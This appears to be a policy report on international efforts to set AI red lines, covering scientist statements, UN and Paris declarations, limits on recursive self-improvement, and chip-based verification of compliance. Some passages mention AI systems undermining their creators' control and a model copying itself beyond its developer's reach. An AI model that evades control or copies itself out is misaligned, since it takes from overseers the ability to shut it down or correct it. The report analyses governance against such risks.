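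At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed international agreements and institutions to handle AI emergencies if prevention fails. They also proposed research on verification, so that states could check safety claims without having to trust one another. In Shanghai in July 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked for red lines that outsiders can verify, and for an international body to coordinate the standards. No 2026 meeting in the series seems to have produced a public statement.

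The organisers report that Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the Beijing list, but no government has adopted it. The dialogues show that specialists from the two countries can agree on what to fear despite the countries' rivalry. They are weaker evidence of agreement between the two scientific communities as a whole, because the organisers chose the guests and many of the same people signed each time.

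### The Global Call and the leaders' statement

The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried to turn such agreement among experts into an agreement among governments. Its organisers launched it during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. They wanted governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted more than 200 signers, including ten Nobel laureates, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Support has since grown to more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organisations.

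The signers named dangers, such as engineered pandemics and the manipulation of children, but left it to governments to choose the lines. This probably helped them gather so many signatures, but it left the hardest part undone. The deadline is less than four weeks away and governments have not opened negotiations, so it will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

Some governments responded with a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Finland and Norway. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published it on 21 September 2026. The first 22 signers included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, and three foreign ministers. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries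 four days later, and AI Safety Connect, a non-profit that campaigned for more to join, counted more than 27 heads of state and government.

The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also said UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds or any response to crossing one beyond convening states.

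The United States and China did not sign, and the three companies that lead frontier AI are all American. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) noted in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. A day later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

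### Limits on recursive self-improvement

Three non-profits, AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and the French group CeSIA, thought the leaders should go further. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, published on 24 September 2026, they urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". They argued that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond, and that self-improving AI would widen the gap. Companies have thresholds for recursive self-improvement, but they "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

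The signers therefore want governments to set one threshold for all developers and have outsiders verify compliance. Developers would have to convince an independent authority that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Covering internal use is essential for this red line because a company could automate its research for months without releasing anything. The signers also want auditors, rather than companies, to decide what to examine, and governments to be able to shut systems down in a crisis. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed.

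It is much less clear where the threshold should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* found no consensus on which signs should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. Suppose a company hands over its research in four steps:

1. AI writes code, and engineers review it.
2. AI runs experiments that researchers have chosen.
3. AI chooses the experiments, and people approve only the large training runs.
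4. AI trains its successor and puts it to work without asking anyone.

The leading companies took step 1 long ago, and few people would prohibit it. Many people would prohibit step 4, but AI might already have sped up research enormously by then. A limit at step 2 or 3 would do more, but it would force companies to give up methods they already use or will soon use.

Governments could instead limit the rate of progress, as Anthropic tries to do with its own threshold. But METR's estimates for Anthropic fell on both sides of a doubling, so two governments could disagree over the same data about whether a company had broken the limit. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to work on its successor, like Anthropic's 14-day experiment, is much easier to inspect, but it is a weaker limit because older models can keep doing research in the meantime.

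The Future of Life Institute wants a complete halt to the development of recursive self-improvement. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, listed this in September alongside licences for AI developers, criminal liability for executives and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes AI company staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July as warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", though they did not ask for a limit.

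### The Paris Call and the request for a framework

The next international text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, did include companies. It came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. Six governments signed on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did four civil society groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined by the next day. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

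The developers make the most concrete promise. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl, they commit to mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. Such mechanisms would help with an agent that misbehaves on the company's own servers, but not with one that has copied itself elsewhere.

Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practice, so a company could argue that it already does enough. The signers agreed to explore whether a new mechanism would help with sharing reports of serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The official French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, but the official Canadian version does not.

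Two weeks later, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to go further and develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods for evaluating and verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

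In effect, Guterres's request moves the Global Call's deadline back by about 11 months. He cannot force any government to meet the new deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to press for it. The summit was as much about access to AI as about limits on it. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic amount of computing power.

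### The example of autonomous weapons

Researchers have already tried to get governments to draw a red line for AI. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a person deciding. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed, including Russell and Demis Hassabis. They argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare materials and so would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators.

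States were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons. That convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. In 2019 the participants endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. But they could not agree on what counts as meaningful human control, or on whether to negotiate a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could still prevent a treaty in Geneva.

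On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the states agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The states left open whether the result will be binding, because the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and Russia also resisted binding rules. Three days later, Guterres repeated his call to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

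While the diplomats talked, armies bought and used more and more autonomous drones, which made a ban harder to accept. The same convention had worked much faster on lasers designed to blind people, which states prohibited in 1995, before any army had used them widely. These lasers were easy to define, and armies lost little by giving them up. A ban on AI copying itself onto other people's computers looks more like the ban on blinding lasers, since few companies or armies would want a model they can't switch off, while a limit on recursive self-improvement looks more like the proposed ban on autonomous weapons.

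Countries that want a treaty can also leave a forum that works by consensus. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this and signed their own treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The treaty still had a large effect because landmines were in use in many of the countries that joined. For frontier AI, a treaty without the United States would cover none of the three leading companies at home, though it could still affect what they sell abroad.

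### How inspectors could verify a limit

Most proposals for verification start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. Governments could register each chip at the factory and require owners to report sales and moves. Inspectors could then visit data centres to check that the chips were there and find out what they had been used for.

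Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described in 2023 how the last step might work. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would later hand over a record of its training runs. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips, read the snapshots and rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched.

The inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share *f* of a company's chips took part in a secret training run and the inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one that took part is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% of the chips took part, 300 checks give a 95% chance of discovery. If only 0.1% did, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. These numbers hardly depend on how many chips the company owns, but they assume that the register is complete and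 the snapshots are genuine. Smugglers have already moved advanced chips past US export controls, and an owner with physical possession of a chip has plenty of time to tamper with it.

| Proposal | What it could reveal | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Who has how much computing power | Technically simple, but no international register exists; a US order of 2023 to report large clusters lasted until January 2025 |
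| Location checks | Whether a chip is where its owner says | Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 |
| Snapshots and other records on chips | Whether a chip trained an undeclared model | Research stage |
| Inspections | Whether records match what a company does | Evaluators work inside a few companies by invitation; no international inspectors |
| International agency | Whether countries keep an agreement | An idea that some governments have agreed to explore |

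Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually verify compliance with international AI rules by combining six largely independent methods. These include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. Many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted one of the strictest agreements. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so inspectors would have to monitor many universities and ordinary companies as well as AI laboratories. The limit would also have to fall over time,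 because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

Counting chips helps much less with recursive self-improvement. A monitoring device would have trouble distinguishing a chip that runs an automated AI researcher from one that runs a coding assistant for a customer. Inspectors would need access to the company's internal records and private conversations with its staff. OpenAI's evaluators have had only partial access to these.

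Supporters of an international AI agency often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's record is partly encouraging, but its inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared, so they missed a secret weapons programme that was discovered after the 1991 war. Governments then agreed to broader inspection powers in 1997, forty years after founding the IAEA. A large data centre is at least as hard to hide as an enrichment plant, but a finished model is easier to hide because it fits on a few hard disks.

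### Objections and replies

Many people doubt that rival powers would accept any of these measures. Brookings (2026) judged that the gap between the United States and China widened over that summer's summits. Neither country signed the leaders' statement or the Paris Call. In 2025 China did propose a world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai, but supporting such a body does not mean it would accept inspections.

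Supporters reply that rivals have accepted limits before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That is a red line, though it has no test for violations and no one to verify compliance, and neither side probably had to give up anything it wanted. Giving up faster AI research would be a great sacrifice for both, and they would accept it only if they feared losing control of AI more than losing to each other.

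The countries that have signed could also act without the two powers by banning the sale of models that cross a red line. Together these countries are a large market, especially with the EU. A ban should work fairly well against dangerous products, but badly against AI that a company uses only for its own research or that an army uses in secret.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, because an inspector who can see what a company trains might also learn how to copy it. American arms inspectors dealt with a similar problem under a 1987 treaty, when they had to check whether a sealed canister held a prohibited Soviet missile or a permitted one. They measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, and the readings differed enough to identify the missile without revealing the design. Researchers hope to build devices that confirm an AI training run stayed within the limits and reveal nothing else,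 but none is yet good enough for governments to rely on for their security.

Smaller countries fear that the large powers would write the rules to suit themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and offered other countries access to peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for forgoing them. A limit on frontier AI could likewise preserve the United States' lead. The regional chip pools proposed in Barbados would be a similar bargain, giving poorer countries computing power but not much say over what the leading companies build.

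Finally, governments might set a limit too early and in the wrong place. Seven months after the scientists in Beijing included self-copying among their red lines, Anthropic stopped treating early forms of that ability as a reason for stricter safeguards. NIH was able to relax its recombinant DNA rules within a few years, but a treaty would change much more slowly if every parliament had to approve each amendment.

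Negotiators could avoid some of this by putting the principle in the treaty and the numbers in an annex. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, works roughly this way. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new agreement. An AI treaty would need to make loosening a limit just as easy, and it would need scientists who can tell the members when to do either.
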